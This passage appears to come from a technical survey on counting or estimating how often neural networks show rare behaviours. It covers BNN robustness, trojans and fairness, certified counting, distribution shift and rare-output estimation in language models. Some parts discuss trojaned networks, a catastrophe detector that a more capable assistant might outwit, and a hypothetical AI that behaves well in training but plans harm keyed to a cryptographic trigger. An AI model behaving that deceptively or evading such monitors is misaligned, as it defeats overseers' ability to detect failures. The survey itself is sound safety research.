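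Gopalan and colleagues extend their method to inputs whose bits are biased, and to distributions that a narrow branching program can generate. They also count the inputs that satisfy all of k knapsack conditions. In this case the nodes have no single order, because one node may have a larger running total than another for one condition and a smaller one for a different condition, so they add a rounding technique from Martin Dyer. The running time is (n/ε)^O(k²) multiplied by the number of digits in the weights. The method therefore also works for a network whose output neuron is an AND of a few hidden neurons, but the number of hidden neurons is in the exponent of the running time, as it was for exact counting.

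### Why deeper networks have no such scheme

Estimating the count to within a factor of 1 ± ε becomes much harder once a network can represent any formula. The estimate must be exactly 0 if no input triggers the behaviour, and at least 1 − ε if any input does. It would therefore be enough to tell whether any input triggers the behaviour and, for a network built from a formula, whether the formula has a solution.

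Barceló and colleagues conclude that multilayer ReLU networks have no polynomial-time approximation scheme, even a randomised one, unless NP = RP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems with a fast randomised test that never wrongly answers yes and detects a true yes at least half the time. Few researchers expect it to contain all of NP. Baluta and colleagues derive the same result for BNNs. Allowing a larger error doesn't help, because even an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of a million has to distinguish a count of 0 from a count of 1.

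The difficulty remains even when the trigger set is known not to be empty. The earlier networks that check clauses of the form "x or y" always have at least one trigger, the input with every bit set to 1. In any trigger, the bits set to 0 form an independent set, meaning that no clause contains two of them.

We can replace each of the n variables with r copies, and each clause on variables x and y with r² clauses that link every copy of x to every copy of y. An independent set of s original variables then corresponds to (2ʳ − 1)ˢ triggers, because the copies of each variable in the set can take any values except all 1s. If r is n + 3, the largest independent sets account for so much of the total that an estimate within a factor of 2 is enough to determine their size. Finding that size is NP-hard, so approximating the count is hard even for these networks.

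### Halving the trigger set at random

Approximate counters for multilayer networks use a SAT solver to find triggers instead of testing random inputs. In the 1980s, Larry Stockmeyer showed that a solver for NP problems is enough to approximate a count. Modern SAT solvers made practical versions possible.

The method uses random parity constraints. For each constraint, a coin flip for each input bit decides whether to include it, and one more flip decides whether the included bits must have an even or an odd sum. Each trigger satisfies the constraint with probability ½, so adding m constraints leaves, on average, 1 in 2ᵐ of the triggers. If s triggers remain, the estimated total is s × 2ᵐ.

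The knapsack example with nine solutions shows this on a small scale. If the first constraint requires x₁ + x₃ to be even, four solutions remain (0000, 0100, 0001 and 1010), so the estimate is 4 × 2 = 8. If a second constraint requires x₂ + x₄ to be odd, only 0100 and 0001 remain, and the estimate is again 2 × 4 = 8. If the first constraint had required an odd sum instead, it would have left five solutions, for an estimate of 5 × 2 = 10.

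For a more realistic case, suppose a network with 40 input bits has 5,000 triggers, a rate of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹. Seven constraints leave 5,000/128, or about 39, on average. The SAT solver finds one of them, the counter adds a clause that excludes it, and the two steps repeat until the solver proves that none are left. If the solver finds 42, the estimate is 42 × 128 = 5,376, which is 7.5 percent too high. This count takes 43 calls to the solver, whereas plain sampling would need about 220 million runs on average to hit a single trigger.

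The number of constraints needed isn't known in advance, so the counter tries different numbers until the remaining triggers fall below a set limit. The estimate is reliable because, for any two triggers, whether one survives does not affect the other's chance of surviving. The variance of the number of survivors is therefore no greater than its average, so with 39 expected survivors the standard deviation is at most about 6, or 16 percent of the average. The number of survivors required grows in proportion to 1/ε². The counter repeats the procedure with new constraints and takes the median of the estimates.

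The result is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ, for any ε and δ the user chooses, however rare the behaviour is. If there are fewer triggers than the limit, the counter can list them all without parity constraints, so the count is exact, and if there are no triggers, the solver proves that none exist.

None of this contradicts the impossibility result, because the method relies on calls to a SAT solver, and any call may take exponential time. Long parity constraints are difficult for ordinary SAT solvers, so these counters use solvers that handle them by Gaussian elimination. In their survey of counting methods, Zhang and colleagues describe variants that replace parity with modular arithmetic on whole numbers, which suits inputs of more than one bit.

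### NPAQ

Baluta and colleagues' tool, NPAQ, applies this method to BNNs. It represents each neuron's cardinality constraint as a small sorting circuit that moves the true literals to the front, so the circuit's k-th output is 1 exactly when at least k literals are true. The formula grows linearly with the size of the network, and NPAQ writes it in at most a minute.

NPAQ counts only distinct settings of the input variables, so the formula's extra variables don't inflate the count. Baluta and colleagues prove that this count is correct if every trigger extends to at least one solution of the formula and every solution contains a trigger. The encodings keep this property when joined with AND, so the proof for individual neurons also applies to the whole network.

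The tests covered 84 BNNs with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. Some classified MNIST digits reduced to 10 by 10 black-and-white pixels, and others used 66 binary features from census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The largest had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons. In most tests ε was 0.8 and δ was 0.2, so an estimate had at least an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count.

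NPAQ finished 1,025 of 1,056 counts, each within 24 hours on one processor core with 4 gigabytes of memory. Of the 31 failures, 27 involved the largest design. The running time depended little on how common the behaviour was. Reducing ε from 0.8 to 0.1 in three of the census tests made counting about 16 times slower on average but changed the estimates by no more than about 10 percent.

**Robustness.** For 30 test images, NPAQ estimated how many images at a given distance each network misclassified:

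| Neurons in each hidden layer | Test accuracy | Up to 2 flips | Exactly 3 | Exactly 4 | Exactly 5 | Unfinished counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.10% | 16.47% | 17.48% | 22.27% | 0 |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.63% | 21.74% | 23.69% | 27.91% | 0 |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.25% | 14.85% | 16.28% | 24.04% | 4 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.15% | 16.03% | 21.17% | 38.70% | 22 |

The most accurate network had by far the highest share of misclassified images at five flips. But 17 of its 30 counts at that distance did not finish, so the average may not be representative.

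Baluta and colleagues also tested two forms of adversarial training. In 11 of 16 comparisons, the retrained network misclassified more images within two flips than the original did. The guarantee is too weak to confirm any of these differences. If two estimates may each be off by a factor of 1.8, their ranges overlap unless the estimates differ by a factor of more than 3.24, and the largest difference was a factor of about 1.9. Each count also covers only 5,051 images, so a program could have tried them all in a fraction of a second.

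**Trojans.** Baluta and colleagues put trojans in 20 networks by training them to give a chosen answer whenever a fixed pattern of pixels appeared, and saved each network at three stages of training. They measured how often the pattern produced that answer, both in a test set and across all possible images with the pattern, where the other 96 pixels could take any values. The two results were often very different. One network gave the chosen answer on 77.70 percent of the test images with the pattern, but on only 0.19 percent of all possible images with it. The two measures agreed on which stage had the most effective trojan for only 10 of the 20 networks.

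**Fairness.** For the census networks, NPAQ counted the inputs on which changing only a person's marital status, gender or race changed the predicted income. These made up 19 percent of inputs on average. The direction of the bias varied between networks. In one network, changing "female" to "male" raised the prediction on 9.13 percent of inputs and lowered it on 2.07 percent. In another, it raised the prediction on 5.84 percent and lowered it on 10.19 percent.

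In these results, NPAQ separately counted the inputs on which the prediction stayed the same, rose and fell, so exact shares would add up to 100 percent. Each of the 12 published sets of shares adds up to between 98.4 and 103.1 percent, which suggests that these estimates were far more accurate than the guarantee requires. NPAQ's estimates are not always this accurate, as the comparison with BDD4BNN's exact counts showed.

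Few of the published results needed a method that works for rare behaviours. Apart from one fairness result that rounds to 0.00 percent, the lowest share that Baluta and colleagues report is 0.15 percent. Sampling can estimate that share to within 10 percent with about 67,000 runs. Each robustness test involves at most about 75 million images, and trying them all at a million a second would take just over a minute. NPAQ would have an advantage for a behaviour that is very rare in a space too large to enumerate.

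### Counts with a certificate

A bug can also make an approximate count wrong. The estimate depends on the solver correctly detecting when no triggers remain, and a bug that makes it stop early would lower the count without any visible sign. Yang and colleagues therefore built a counter that produces a certificate for a separate program to check.

The certificate records how many parity constraints the counter used and which triggers remained. The checker tests that each listed trigger satisfies the formula and the constraints. It then obtains and checks a step-by-step proof that there are no others. Yang and colleagues verified the proof checker with formal methods down to its machine code. During development, the process exposed a bug in which the solver reversed a neuron's constraint without updating its record of the affected inputs. This bug would have been hard to find with ordinary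 testing.

A valid certificate proves that the counter ran the algorithm correctly for the random constraints it drew, but not that those constraints split the trigger set evenly. With δ at 0.2, a certified estimate can still be off by more than the stated factor up to one time in five. A certificate that there are no triggers is an ordinary proof, because it involves no random constraints.

The other improvement is a solver that treats each neuron as a single constraint instead of thousands of clauses. It tracks how many of a neuron's inputs are true and how many are still undecided. If the neuron must fire and can do so only if every undecided input is true, the solver sets them all to true. This makes certificates much shorter, because a certificate for the clause version must list the values of all the extra variables for every remaining trigger.

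Yang and colleagues tested the counter on NPAQ's 960 robustness queries, with the same ε and δ and a limit of 5,000 seconds for counting:

| Method | Finished counts | Certified counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ganak, a counter for exact counts | 424 | – |
| Approximate counter on clauses, no certificate | 770 | – |
| Approximate counter on clauses, with certificates | 663 | 41 |
| New counter, no certificate | 868 | – |
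| New counter, with certificates | 832 | 827 |

On the queries that both methods certified, the new counter was 218 times faster. It finished 36 fewer queries when it had to write certificates, but almost all of the certificates passed the check.

Deciding whether any misclassified image exists was much easier than estimating how many there are. The same solver answered that question for all 960 queries within 75 seconds each when it wasn't writing proofs. Of these queries, 125 had no misclassified images, and Yang and colleagues certified this for 124.

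The approximate counter finished about twice as many queries as the exact one. However, the tests used the same 10-by-10 images and networks of at most 400 hidden neurons that Baluta and colleagues used in 2019. At that size, trying every image would have answered each query exactly in little more than a minute. Yang and colleagues hope to extend their method to large binarized vision and language models, but they did not test it on any.

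## Can a count bound the rate of rare failures?

A count describes a function over all its possible inputs, but a developer who wants to promise that a system will fail in at most one use in a trillion has to connect that count to the failures that matter and the inputs that will occur. This requires a test for failure that is itself a formula or a network, a formally stated input distribution, and a proof that the failure rate does not exceed the promised limit.

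### A test for failure

Some failures are easy to write as formulas. For robustness, Baluta and colleagues use a formula that only compares the network's answers on two similar images, assuming that changing a few pixels does not change the correct answer. No such shortcut exists for all 2⁷⁸⁴ images, so a formula for "the network misreads this image" would need a rule for which digit, if any, each image shows. Developers can't write that rule down, which is why they train a network.

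A second network can act as the test when there is no formula. One set of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) involves a network that generates camera images of a vehicle at a requested distance. Another network uses the image to estimate the distance, and a failure is an estimate too far from the requested distance.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* applies this idea to a hypothetical AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action that causes large-scale harm. A "catastrophe detector" reads each suggestion and outputs 1 if it is catastrophic. The assistant and the detector form one larger network, whose trigger set consists of the inputs that lead to a flagged suggestion. The Center does not yet know how to build a good enough detector. By default, it proposes using a weaker,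 trusted AI system that has more time than the assistant, can question the assistant about its suggestions, and can run experiments to check the answers.

A detector's false alarms make the upper limit on the failure rate higher than necessary, but the limit remains valid. If harmless outputs set off the detector at a rate of 10⁻⁸, no proof can bring the limit below 10⁻⁸. Missed failures can make the limit too low. If the detector catches at least a share q of all failures, weighted by probability, the true rate is at most the flagged rate divided by q. For a detector that catches one failure in 100, a limit of 10⁻¹² on the flagged rate therefore gives a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ on the true rate, which may still be useful. But if the detector never catches some kinds of failure, even a count of 0 gives no limit on them. The Alignment Research Center considers this a serious risk when the assistant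 is more capable than the detector, because the assistant might be able to identify harmful actions that the detector can't recognise.

### Realistic inputs are a tiny share of all inputs

Suppose, for illustration, that 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2⁷⁸⁴ black-and-white images look like scans of handwritten digits. A network that fails on exactly these images has a uniform failure rate of 2⁻⁶⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²⁰⁶, although it fails every time anyone uses it. A uniform limit of 10⁻¹² therefore allows any failure rate on realistic images. The uniform rate can also be almost exactly 1 for a network that never fails in use, if it fails on all the other images.

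The trojan tests showed the same gap. One network's trojan worked on most test images with the pattern but on very few of all possible images with it. Baluta and colleagues suggest weighting the count to handle other input distributions, but leave this to future work.

In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) show that unrealistic inputs are also a problem for yes-or-no verification. When they searched for images that a digit classifier labels as 0 or 9 with low confidence, an ordinary verifier returned meaningless noise. To restrict the search to typical images, they used a flow model, an invertible network that turns random numbers into images and gives the probability density of each image. They designed it so that, for any q, the most typical images with a total probability of q correspond to a simple region around the origin in the space of random numbers. The counterexamples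 then came from within the data distribution.

A proof of this kind can give an upper limit on the failure rate without any counting. If the most typical region has probability q and no image in it fails, the failure rate is at most 1 − q. A limit of 10⁻¹² requires a region with probability 1 − 10⁻¹², which need not be much wider than a region with probability 0.99. For 784 independent random numbers that follow a Laplace distribution, it extends only about 17 percent further from the origin.

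It is much harder to know whether the model of the image distribution is accurate for such rare images. A training set of 70,000 images contains almost nothing that should occur once in a million images, let alone once in a trillion. The proof gives a valid limit on the failure rate under the model's distribution, but relying on that limit in practice requires evidence that the training images can't provide.

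### Putting a generator in front of the network

A generator is a program or network that turns random bits into realistic inputs. If it reads k random bits, we can connect it to the network being tested and the failure test, then count how many of the 2ᵏ possible bit strings lead to a failure. Dividing this count by 2ᵏ gives the failure rate under the generator's distribution. The random bits are fair and independent, so the counting rules for diagrams and circuits apply even though the tested network's inputs may depend on one another.

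For example, suppose neighbouring bits in the four-input network tend to agree. The generator sets x₁ to a random bit. Each later bit copies the one before it, unless two fresh random bits are both 1, in which case it takes the opposite value. The generator uses seven random bits, which have 128 possible settings. Nine of these produce the trigger 1100 and one produces the trigger 1010, so the rate is 10/128, or 7.8 percent, compared with 12.5 percent under the uniform distribution.

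The combined function has seven inputs instead of four and includes the generator's logic. Real generators add far more inputs and logic. The bound of (n + 1)ᵐ nodes per level still applies if all the weights are +1, −1 or 0, but n is now the number of random bits and m is the width of the generator's first layer. With 100 random bits and 50 neurons in that layer, the bound is about 10¹⁰⁰, which is useless because the random bits have only about 10³⁰ settings.

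A generator can also destroy the structure that kept Shi and colleagues' compiled networks small, which is that neighbouring patches of the image share few pixels. If each random bit affects the whole image, every patch depends on all of them, and the diagram can no longer finish one part of the image before starting the next.

If a generator uses few random bits, a program can try every setting of them, so no compilation is needed. But with k random bits, every rate is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ, so a nonzero rate as low as 10⁻¹² requires at least 40 bits. Trying all 2⁴⁰ settings would take about 13 days at a million settings per second.

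With continuous inputs, a generator can make verification easier, because the difficulty depends mainly on the number of inputs. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a wing-mounted camera. They trained a generator on 10,000 runway images of 8 by 16 pixels from a flight simulator. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading and two random numbers, so the combined network has four inputs instead of 128. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for every image the generator can produce.

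Even so, adding a generator makes the network larger. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the generator replaces 1,024 pixels with five numbers, but it has about 430,000 weights, roughly twice as many as the controller it feeds. Katz and colleagues had to replace their original generator with a simpler ReLU network because most verification tools could not handle the original. One of the two replacements they tried showed signs of mode collapse, in which a generator produces too little variety.

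The proof doesn't cover images that the generator can't produce. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes the same limitation for any guarantee that uses a generative model to specify the inputs. Katz and colleagues therefore measured how close the generator can come to each training image. This can reveal training images that the generator fails to match, but not gaps in the training images themselves, which all came from one 200-metre stretch of a single runway.

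### When the inputs change

Suppose we have a limit on the failure rate under a test distribution P, and the inputs in use follow another distribution, Q. If no input is more than K times as likely under Q as under P, then

rate under Q = Σ Q(x) ≤ Σ K P(x) = K × rate under P,

where both sums run over the trigger set. The failure rate therefore rises by at most a factor of K. No smaller factor would work in general, because every trigger may become exactly K times as likely.

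The 30-bit alarm reaches this limit. If the probability that each bit equals 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the alarm's only trigger becomes 1.8³⁰ (about 46 million) times as likely, and the rate rises by the same factor.

Small changes to the probabilities of many bits can also make K very large. For 784 independent pixels, raising each pixel's probability of being black from 0.50 to 0.51 gives a K of 1.02⁷⁸⁴, or about 5.5 million. A limit of 10⁻¹² then becomes 5.5 × 10⁻⁶. The actual rate may rise much less, because K depends only on the input whose probability rises by the largest factor.

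If we know the ratio Q(x)/P(x) for every input, we don't need K. We can get the exact new rate by multiplying each trigger's probability under P by its ratio and adding the results. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) uses this identity to control risk from samples, and notes that estimating the ratios adds further error. Assuming only a limit on the ratio is weaker, and *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) describes this as common in sensitivity analysis. Someone has to justify either assumption with knowledge of how the inputs will change.

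No finite K exists if an input that occurs in use had zero probability in the test distribution. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) gives an example in which the test distribution is uniform over n values and the distribution in use is uniform over the same values and one more. We can still bound the failure rate by treating the new value as a failure. With n = 1,000, the new value has a probability of 1/1,001, so the bound is about 0.001 even if the tested failure rate was 10⁻¹².

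A tester can keep K small by choosing a broad test distribution, such as an equal mixture of ten candidate distributions. No input is more than ten times as likely under any one candidate as under the mixture, so the failure rate under each candidate is at most ten times the mixture's limit. One candidate could be the distribution of inputs produced by a red team, a group that searches for inputs that cause failures. The Alignment Research Center points out that a red team's method can be treated as a distribution. We can then ask how likely the method is to find a failure, even if it has never found one.

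An attacker who knows a trigger can submit it every time, which raises its probability to 1. If that input had a probability of 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ in the test distribution, then K, the ratio of the two probabilities, is 2⁷⁸⁴. Only a proof that no trigger exists protects against such an attacker.

### Upper limits without full compilation

An estimate can be far below the true rate without any sign that it is wrong. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input in one layer, computes it again in the next, and outputs 1 if the two results agree. The results always agree, so the network outputs 1 on every input. But a method that models one layer at a time may treat the two results as independent coin flips and estimate that the network outputs 1 on half of them. If a failure required 40 such agreements, each for a different function,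 multiplying the estimates would give a failure rate of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹², for a network that fails on every input.

A proved upper limit rules out this kind of mistake, and it doesn't require compiling the exact function. If a simpler function accepts every trigger, and perhaps other inputs, its count is at least the number of triggers. The simplest way to get such a function is to drop a condition. The four-input network outputs 1 when h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. If we drop the condition on h₂, the function accepts every input for which h₁ is 1, which is 8 of the 16. There are therefore at most 8 triggers, and the true count is 2.

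Treating the two conditions as independent gives ¼, as before. This is closer to the truth but only an estimate, because nothing guarantees that it is high enough. The inputs for which h₁ and h₂ are both 1 show why:

| Method | h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 | h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the condition on h₂ | at most 8/16 | at most 8/16 |
| Treat h₁ and h₂ as independent | about 4/16 | about 4/16 |
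| True rate | 2/16 | 6/16 |

The two neurons tend to agree because they share inputs, so treating them as independent overestimates the rate of failures that require them to differ and underestimates the rate of failures that require both to be 1.

An estimated failure rate can be far below a proved limit. In the earlier example, a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with probability 10⁻⁶. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has probability 10⁻¹⁸. Without independence, the separate probabilities prove only that the rate is at most 10⁻⁶, because the conditions may always occur together.

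Merging nodes in a decision diagram loses less information than dropping a whole neuron. The merged diagram, called a relaxed decision diagram, accepts every input that the exact diagram accepts, and possibly others, so its count is an upper bound on the exact count. Castro, Cire and Beck (2022), in *Decision Diagrams for Discrete Optimization*, trace the idea to a 2007 paper by Andersen and colleagues. Researchers in optimisation use these diagrams to bound the best value a solution can reach.

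Castro and colleagues use the condition

7x₁ + 5x₂ + 4x₃ + x₄ ≤ 8,

which 8 of the 16 inputs satisfy. After x₁ and x₂, the running total is 0, 5 or 7, since a total of 12 already exceeds the limit. Suppose we allow only two nodes at this level, so two totals have to share one. In *DD-suite* (2026), which presents a software package for building decision diagrams, the merged node keeps the smallest total. Any later bits that would have kept a larger total within the limit also keep the smaller one within it, so the merger can't lose a solution.

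| Totals merged after x₂ | Total kept | Count | Inputs wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 8 | none |
| 5 and 7 | 5 | 8 | none |
| 0 and 5 | 0 | 10 | 0110, 0111 |
| 0 and 7 | 0 | 10 | 1010, 1011 |
| 0, 5 and 7 | 0 | 12 | all four |

The choice of nodes to merge can therefore determine whether the count is exact or only a loose limit. In *Decision Diagram-Based Branch-and-Bound with Caching for Dominance and Suboptimality Detection* (2022), the user sets a maximum number of nodes per level, and the program merges nodes in any level that exceeds it. With no maximum, the diagram is exact. Gopalan and colleagues' approximation scheme merges nodes in a similar way, but uses as many nodes as it needs to guarantee a chosen accuracy. A fixed maximum keeps the diagram small but gives no such guarantee.

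Deleting nodes gives a lower limit on the count. If we reject every input that reaches the total of 7, the count falls from 8 to 6. The same idea works for circuits. *Knowledge Compilation of Logic Programs Using Approximation Fixpoint Theory* (2015) describes a compiler for logic programs that builds one formula that is too strict and another that is too lenient. The user can stop the compiler at any time, and the true weighted count lies between the two formulas' weighted counts.

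For a neural network, each node in the diagram holds a running total for every first-layer neuron. In the four-input network, a trigger needs a high total for h₁ and a low one for h₂, so a merged node must keep the higher h₁ total and the lower h₂ total. After x₁ and x₂, the possible pairs of totals are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). Merging the first two gives (1, 0), and merging the last two gives (2, 1). The resulting diagram accepts 4 of the 16 inputs. This fraction matches the estimate of ¼, but it is a proved upper limit because merging never excludes an input that triggers the behaviour.

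In a deeper network, a higher total for one neuron may make the behaviour more likely on some inputs and less likely on others, so the merged node can keep a range of totals for each neuron. After the last bit, a yes-or-no verifier checks whether any totals in these ranges could trigger the behaviour, and the diagram rejects only if the verifier proves that none can. Cases the verifier can't settle count towards the upper limit, like the undecided boxes in the interval methods for ReLU networks.

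### How tight the limit must be

An upper limit is useful if it is below the rate the developer can tolerate, even if it is far above the true rate. If the true rate is 10⁻¹² and the tolerable rate is 10⁻⁹, the limit can be up to 1,000 times too high and still be useful. But if some inputs may be 1,000 times as likely in use as in testing, the factor K takes up this whole margin, and the limit under the test distribution has to be exact.

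The analysis also can't drop many conditions. If a failure requires 40 independent conditions, each with probability ½, its rate is about 9 × 10⁻¹³. Dropping one condition doubles the limit, and dropping ten raises it to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, just below the tolerable rate, so the analysis has to account for at least 30 of them. Merging can also raise the limit. If inputs reach a node with probability 10⁻⁶ and it accepts all of them when it should reject them all, the limit is at least 10⁻⁶, about a million times the true rate.

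The same problem affects any part of the input space that an analysis leaves out. A Gaussian distribution extends to infinity, so Li and colleagues begin with a large box that contains, for example, more than 99.999 percent of its probability. A proved upper limit has to count the remainder, up to 10⁻⁵, as failures. This matters little for the rates of about 1 percent in their tests, but it is far too much for a rate of 10⁻¹². Enlarging the box solves this. With five independent inputs, a box that extends 4.8 standard deviations in each direction leaves out about 10⁻⁵, and one that extends 7.4 leaves out less than 10⁻¹². The undecided regions inside the box are much harder to reduce.

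de Colnet and Mengel (2020), in *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge Compilation*, distinguish two ways to measure how close a simpler function is to the original. A weak approximation may be wrong on a fixed share ε of all inputs. For a behaviour with a rate of 10⁻¹², the function that always outputs 0 is then an excellent approximation, since it is wrong on only one input in a trillion. It accepts none of the triggers, so it provides no upper limit. A strong approximation may be wrong on at most ε times as many inputs as there are triggers, so its count is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true one.

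De Colnet and Mengel prove that some functions with few triggers need exponentially large d-DNNFs even for a strong approximation. A d-DNNF that accepts every trigger gives an upper limit on their number, and if that limit is at most 1 + ε times the true count, the d-DNNF is a strong approximation. So no small d-DNNF can give such a tight limit for these functions. The theorem does not rule out looser limits, such as one 1,000 times too high.

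Their examples are linear codes, which are sets of solutions to systems of parity equations, so Gaussian elimination can still count the solutions exactly. However, this requires knowing that the function is a system of parity equations, which may be hard to recognise in a trained network.

### Counting without finding

A compiled form gives both the number of triggers and examples of them, because one can follow its edges to an accepted input. Other ways of counting may not reveal any triggers. For example, suppose a network takes two 1,024-bit numbers and misbehaves only if their product is N, a fixed number known to be the product of two different 1,024-bit primes. Prime factorisation is unique, so there are exactly two triggers, the two primes in either order. The uniform rate is 2⁻²⁰⁴⁷, or about 10⁻⁶¹⁶.

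If whoever chose the primes has destroyed them, nobody can produce a trigger, because there is no known way to factor such a large number in a feasible time on an ordinary computer. Multiplying two numbers is easy, so the network can still be fairly small. The function also has a small OBDD, with at most 4,096 nodes, because it accepts only two inputs of 2,048 bits each. But building the OBDD would reveal the factors, so compiling the network into one is as hard as factoring. Approximate counters that use a SAT solver have the same problem, since they have to find triggers to count them.

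For uniformly random inputs, the network is safer than any test could show. It is still dangerous if someone kept the primes, because they can trigger the behaviour at will. The Alignment Research Center mentions a similar possibility for an AI system that behaves well during training but intends to cause harm later. The system could choose a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve, and misbehave only when the solution appears in its input. Testers could not create such an input, but these inputs might become common after someone published the solution.

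Finding one trigger among the 784-bit images shows only that the rate under uniform sampling is at least 2⁻⁷⁸⁴. Developers can train the network to behave correctly on that input, but they need a count or a proof to know how many others remain.

Even telling whether a trigger exists can be hard. A network can check whether its input satisfies a fixed logical formula and misbehave only if it does. Suppose the formula has either no solution or exactly one. In 1986, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved that a fast way to distinguish these two cases would give a fast randomised algorithm for SAT, which few researchers expect to exist. Their proof uses random parity constraints, like those in approximate counters, to reduce a large set of solutions to one.

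The Alignment Research Center considers a collection of such functions in which half have no trigger and half have one. For a function with N possible inputs, it regards 1/(2N) as a reasonable estimate of the rate. This estimate is correct on average over the collection but wrong for every function in it, since each true rate is either 0 or 1/N. Unless we determine whether a function has a trigger, the lowest upper limit we can prove for its rate is 1/N. For a formula with 784 variables, that limit is about 10⁻²³⁶, which is low enough for any use with uniformly random inputs but gives no protection if the one possible trigger is an input that someone will send.

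## What can be done for language models?

Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, so a prompt of 100 tokens takes about 1,560 bits to specify. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ such prompts, close to the square of the number of black-and-white images with 784 pixels.

Language models are also much harder to compile than BNNs. Nearly all of them are transformers, which represent each token as a long list of real numbers (its activations) and repeatedly mix the lists of different tokens in a step called attention. Even the small transformers that Wu and Hilton tested use 512 numbers per token. If a network with 1,560 input bits had 512 first-layer neurons with weights of only +1, −1 and 0, the bound of (n + 1)ᵐ nodes per level would be about 10¹⁶³⁵, far more than the number of prompts.

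Nobody appears to have published an exact compilation of a full language model. Researchers either estimate the rate without proving anything about it, or prove bounds that cover only a very small model or a single prompt.

### Looking for triggers and correcting for the search

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Without random sampling, it outputs the token with the highest logit. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, the behaviour is outputting a particular target token, which they chose because the model rarely outputs it.

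The prompts have 21 to 34 tokens, and the token at each position is drawn independently. The eight input distributions include strings of hexadecimal characters, random English words, random Spanish words, and fragments of Python code that always end with a colon. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times per target, which is too few for most targets to appear even once under plain sampling.

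Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a new distribution that makes the behaviour more common. Each sampled input x that triggers the behaviour counts as p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability under the original distribution and q(x) is its probability under the new one. All other inputs count as 0. The average of these values is an unbiased estimate of the behaviour's rate under the original distribution if the new distribution can produce every trigger.

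For the 30-bit alarm, we could draw each bit as 1 with probability 0.9. The alarm then goes off in 4.2 percent of samples, and we weight each hit by 1/1.8³⁰, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁸. Multiplying these two numbers gives the correct uniform rate of 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Estimating this rate with an error of 10 percent takes about 2,300 samples, compared with 107 billion for plain sampling.

It is easy to choose a good new distribution for the alarm because we know its trigger. For language models, Wu and Hilton's methods have to find one:

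- **Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS)** changes the token probabilities at each position separately. It multiplies the probability of token x at position i by exp(sᵢ(x)/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The score sᵢ(x) comes from the gradient of the target's logit, and estimates how much placing x at position i would raise that logit. T controls how strongly the scores affect the probabilities. The method updates the scores after every batch of 256 prompts.
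- **Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS)** takes a random walk through the prompts, changing one token at a time, and spends more time on prompts that give the target a high logit. Wu and Hilton adapted its steps from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. Unlike ITGIS, it can favour combinations of tokens, such as prompts whose last two tokens are the same.

Importance sampling does not protect against triggers that the search misses. If most of the rate comes from inputs that the new distribution seldom produces, the estimate can be far too low in nearly every repetition and still be right on average. If the search finds no triggers, the estimate is 0.

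### Extrapolating from ordinary inputs

For some models, the rate of a behaviour is easy to estimate although nobody can find an input that triggers it, as with the network that only two unknown primes can trigger. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that nobody can feasibly reverse, and its output is 256 bits long. Treating those bits as random gives a good estimate of the probability of any chosen hash, 2⁻²⁵⁶.

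Their other two methods therefore run the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolate from its activations. Gaussian Logit Difference, a simple baseline, measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest one. It fits a bell curve to these gaps and uses the curve to estimate how often the target's logit would be the highest.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records 65,536 lists of the 512 activations from which the model computes its logits. It splits each list into two parts, the component along one chosen direction and the remainder. Pairing every component with every remainder gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, artificial lists. The estimate is the share of these that would make the model output the target. A sorting step avoids checking the pairs one by one.

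If the two parts are independent and contribute equally to the behaviour, QLD needs only about 1/√p samples for a rate of p. For a rate of 10⁻⁹, that is about 32,000 samples, compared with a billion for plain sampling. If only one part matters, QLD does no better than plain sampling.

QLD assumes that the parts are independent, but it chooses them only to be uncorrelated, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling, so the assumption was limiting it. An extrapolation like this can be too high or too low, and more samples do not correct the error.

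### Which method came closest

To score an estimate, Wu and Hilton divide the true rate by it to get a ratio r, and compute the loss

r − ln r − 1.

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. An estimate that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The table shows the average loss over the eight input distributions:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
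|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

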